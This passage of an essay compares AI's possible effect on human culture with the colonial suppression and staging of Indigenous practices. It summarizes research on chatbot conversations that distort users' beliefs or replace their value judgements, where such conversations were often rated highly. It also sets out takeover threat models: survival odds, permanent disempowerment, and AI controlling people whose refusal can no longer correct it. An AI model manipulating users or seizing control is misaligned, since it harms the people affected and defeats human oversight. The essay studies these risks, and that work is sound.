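People keep doing some things after machines surpass them, and the board game Go is the best-known case. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) reports a finding by Shin and colleagues that AI's unfamiliar strategies were followed by more novelty and better play among humans. Go players want to beat one another, so a stronger program is little threat to the game, just as cars are little threat to running. A practice is more vulnerable if people keep it up because they need the result. The invented reapers, for example, needed their song only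 until the combine harvester came. Writing a wedding speech may fall in between, since the guests want a good speech but would also like the bride's father to have written it.

### Would people feel the loss?

Sahoo (2026) argues in *Memetic Capture* that people may not notice losing their culture, because culture shapes what they want. People usually notice when they lose a job or when their votes stop counting. But if AI systems gradually changed what people found beautiful or worth defending, they would feel only that their tastes had changed, so they would have no sense of loss to make them resist.

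Sahoo defines memetic capture as a process in which AI takes over the ways communities produce, select, pass on and argue about culture, until culture no longer mainly serves people and they can no longer recognize what has happened. AI systems can make songs and stories, choose which ones reach people, or, most profoundly in Sahoo's view, replace the friends and teachers with whom people work out what they value. If people can still complain of memetic capture, then by this definition it is incomplete, so no survey of its victims could confirm that it is complete.

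Cases involving other kinds of pressure suggest that people often notice when their culture is being lost. The Tumbuka told Lisa Gilman for years that their culture was dying, and parents in Inner Mongolia boycotted schools when officials cut back teaching in Mongolian. But these people remembered how things had been. The members of the German carnival societies, who sincerely defended a borrowed past, are closer to what Sahoo has in mind, as are children who have only known weekend weddings. A loss that nobody feels is therefore more plausible over two or three generations than within one.

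Conversations with chatbots also provide some evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated method to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that a conversation might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements or lead the user to act against their own values. Even the most common severe problem, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe signs of such problems. Some people had Claude write entire romantic messages, down to the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending them. A few who sent such messages later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

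Their regret is evidence against Sahoo's strongest claim, since it shows that these people recognized something was wrong. The ratings support the claim, because people liked the conversations at the time. Sharma and colleagues could see only single chats, so they could not follow anyone for years and measured the potential for harm much better than actual harm.

They also distinguish losing a skill from losing power, which limits the worry. In their view, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but gains satellite navigation has lost only a skill, because she can still go where she wants. The Hawaiian crews might only partly agree, since a satellite receiver doesn't help people who want to know what their ancestors knew.

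Since people might not notice the loss, Sahoo wants governments to measure it. The proposed index is a weighted average of four scores between 0 and 1:

C-HII = w₁π_p + w₂π_s + w₃π_r + w₄π_d

Here π_p is the share of people's attention that goes to works not generated by AI, π_s is the share of recommendation decisions that humans meaningfully oversee, and π_r is the share of social time that people spend with other people. The last score, π_d, compares the diversity of AI output with that of human culture and is capped at 1. Diversity here is Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how evenly things are spread over many categories. Citizens' assemblies would set the weights, which add up to 1. With equal weights and scores of 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, the index would be 0.675.

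The diversity score would be a poor guide to living practices. An AI that produced a convincing pageant for every people on Earth would get a perfect score, even if none of them still held the festivals it portrayed. The score can also rise because human culture has become more uniform. If AI output has a diversity of 1 and human culture has 2, the score is 0.5. If human culture then falls to 1, the score doubles although AI output has not changed. Sahoo acknowledges that the baseline would need adjusting in such a case. The share of time people spend with one another is a better measure, because they can at least teach each other something in that time.

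### Why some writers expect better

Ryan Greenblatt thinks that people could well survive an AI takeover because keeping them alive would take so few resources. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he estimates that sparing them would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it would eventually control. A very slight motive would therefore often be enough. An AI might have one because of its training, or because others with power, such as aliens, would compensate it for keeping people alive. Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a slight motive at about 85 per cent and the chance that it would be enough at about 80 per cent, which gives a roughly 70 per cent chance that an AI would have a sufficient motive. After adding other dangers, such as deaths in the takeover itself, he estimates about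 a one-in-four chance of extinction and expects about half of the people then alive to die.

He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. One commenter, who accepted the form of the argument, put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Most of the disagreement is about whether training leaves an AI with such a motive, which nobody can yet measure in a superintelligence.

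An AI that cared only slightly about people might also do very little for them. Greenblatt notes that it might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software, which could take a thousandth of the resources needed to keep their bodies alive. He counts altering people into someone very different without their consent as death, so the survivors he describes would at least still be themselves. But an AI that cares slightly will presumably choose whatever satisfies it with the fewest resources, so the outcome depends on what it wants. Keeping people in a shelter would satisfy an AI that wants them to be alive, but one that wants human festivals to remain visible could display them without keeping any people.

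*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, is more hopeful about people's quality of life. People have usually treated farm animals and conquered populations badly while getting something out of them. A mature superintelligence would get nothing out of us, so it would not have that reason to make our lives worse. Most people would not want a civilization of intelligent octopuses to die out or suffer if they could prevent it safely and with almost no sacrifice. An AI trained on human writing might feel the same way about us, and it would be competent enough to look after us well. It could aim not to coerce people, and could even leave them problems to solve so they had something to do. But they would still permanently lose nearly all of the universe and any chance of growing to the level of the AIs in charge.

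If this is right, people's practices could pass all four tests for as long as their share of the universe lasted. People would have no power over the AI, but they would still control their own festivals. A commenter replied that Jeff Bezos had Apollo 11 rocket engines raised from the ocean floor and gave them to the Smithsonian. The powerful sometimes pay to preserve things, but they also decide what happens to those things. The same discussion continues with "We don't get to choose what existence means."

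According to another comment, a stingy AI could let everyone die and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives, with AIs pretending to be human to raise the first generation. A superintelligence might reconstruct much more from an archive than any linguist could. Even so, the children would have no human teacher like the navigator the Hawaiians needed.

*Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* makes a different argument, that human decisions remain necessary as long as an AI wants to respect them. If an AI wants to do whatever a certain woman would decide about her village's wedding, it could imagine many possible lives for her, leave out those in which somebody manipulated her or rewrote her brain, and see what she decides in the rest. It can't substitute its own answer, because then it would no longer be following her decision, so her judgement still determines the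 outcome even if the AI carries it out.

This would answer the worry about an AI that decides for people and calls it their choice. It is less reassuring about practices, because the argument allows the woman to exist only in the AI's imagination, in which case no village would actually hold a wedding. A commenter raised the more ordinary problem that people who can always defer to an AI may never learn to make good decisions.

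The sociological objection is that people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards disaster almost without opposition. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike over AI in 2023. Jedlička expects more such resistance as AI spreads, with different results under different governments, so a single worldwide decline is unlikely. Jedlička grants that breaking machines often had only short-lived direct effects. Kulveit and colleagues have a partial answer to the objection, because strikes work only while employers need the strikers.

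### How well does the comparison hold?

In both situations, the keepers have far more power than the people they keep. Halliday could make potlatch hosts choose between surrendering their masks and going to jail, and they had no comparable power over him. An AI that controlled the economy and the police would have a much greater advantage.

The comparison also holds for keepers who judge by appearances, though perhaps for a different reason. Current AI systems reproduce costumes better than conduct, but a future system could know whether the choir still meets on Thursdays and which child is learning the fourth verse. Even a perfect understanding of the practice would not make the system care about it, and the system could still have a goal that the costumes alone would satisfy. Canadian officials had heard for decades from the Kwakwaka'wakw why the potlatch mattered to them, and that was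 partly why the officials wanted to end it.

Heritage officials count festivals, visitors and list entries because these are easy to count, so organizers supply more of them. AI developers train their systems partly on what people approve of in the short term, and the users in Sharma's study approved of conversations that some of them might later regret. A government that tried to protect culture with a diversity score would create a similar incentive. Rules that reward display seem to arise whenever someone has to supervise a practice from a distance, even if no one has bad intentions.

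Human keepers, however, nearly always needed something from the people they kept. That need led them to exploit performers, but it also gave performers bargaining power. Doolin's musicians can walk out, and Moscow's local helpers won concessions. The hopeful essay on LessWrong is right that an AI with no use for people has no reason to exploit them, but it would also have no reason to give in to them. Whether people would be better off depends almost entirely on what the AI wants for them, because they could no longer correct it by refusing to cooperate.

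Communities also survived by keeping places that outsiders couldn't enter, as the potlatch hosts and the Haitian villagers did. An AI with cameras and microphones everywhere could leave people with no such places. People can live with an observer who never acts, and the AI might have no interest in interfering. But if it did interfere, people couldn't keep a practice alive by hiding it, which is how the potlatch survived.

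Outsiders could also change their minds. Parliament eventually dropped the potlatch ban, and museums returned masks. These changes came slowly and depended on officials who retired, voters who disagreed with one another and a public that could feel ashamed. A superintelligence with settled aims might not be open to change in any of these ways. In the gradual version, people would still have governments to petition, although Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state funded by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of recovering it. By this definition, none of the peoples in the historical cases was permanently disempowered.

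People might also ask an AI to protect living practices rather than their forms. UNESCO's treaty asked governments for something close to this, and they responded with a great many festivals. An AI might have better tools. It could pay apprentices, translate for *vimbuza* healers when they deal with the Ministry of Health, and otherwise keep away. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that someone could in principle build an AI that helps people with whatever they are trying to do, but they call it a pipe dream with present methods, in which developers train systems they do not understand.

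Even a willing AI would find the instruction hard to follow. To respect people's control over change, it would have to let them drop a practice, as the Ilongot converts dropped their songs, and from outside this looks just like failing to protect it. Preserving the stakes would be harder still. An AI that guaranteed every canoe a safe arrival would prevent deaths like Eddie Aikau's, and few parents would refuse that guarantee, but the navigator's judgement would then matter much less. To protect the practice fully, the AI would sometimes have to let people fail, and it would have to decide how badly.

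### Were the cases chosen because they went badly?

A critic could object that anyone can make AI look frightening by listing suppressed ceremonies and spoiled festivals. Researchers do mostly choose striking cases, whether they went badly, like the Alarde, or well, like the Hawaiian canoes, so we can't learn much from the published cases about how often things go wrong.

The literature on folklorization is also biased in the opposite direction, because it leaves out the worst outcomes almost by definition. Folklorists can interview only survivors, and peoples whom settlers or epidemics destroyed completely have no descendants to object to how museums present them. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about extinction, the destruction of these peoples is the relevant precedent.

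The cases are better evidence of how things happen than of how often they happen. The order to repeat the Alarde shows that a well-attended display can coincide with a loss of control. No number of such cases would give the probability that an AI would do the same, because the keepers in them were all humans who got tired, had families and wanted other people to think well of them. Jedlička makes a similar point about machine-breaking and the printing press, and uses such analogies only to suggest what to look for.

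### Living peoples as emblems of loss

The other objection is that the comparison can be disrespectful as well as illogical. Salvage collectors treated living people as the last traces of something that was ending, and a writer who points to Indigenous peoples to warn the rest of humanity about its future can easily do the same. Kulveit and colleagues at least describe vibrant cultures rather than dying ones, but they refer to "many Indigenous peoples" without naming any. Sahoo warns that governments could freeze communities by asking what their values are, then describes the "quiet marginalisation" of Indigenous communities by AI, also in general terms.

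The comparison can also treat all of humanity as the victim, although in the precedents one part of humanity did this to another. If AI does push some people out of their own culture, it is unlikely to happen to everyone at once. Sahoo argues that systems trained mostly on English and Western material already put smaller cultures at a disadvantage. If so, the peoples in these precedents would be among the first affected by AI, rather than an analogy for what it might do to others.

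Leaving them out would be no better, since it would discard most of what people know about living under powerful keepers. Names and dates help, because a sentence like "the Kwakwaka'wakw held potlatches in secret in the 1930s" doesn't imply that they live the same way now. It also helps to treat them as people who have worked on the problem. Te Hiku Media decided who may use its recordings of Māori speech, and Aboriginal Tasmanians decided to keep the palawa kani dictionary among themselves, both at a time when they could still refuse outsiders.
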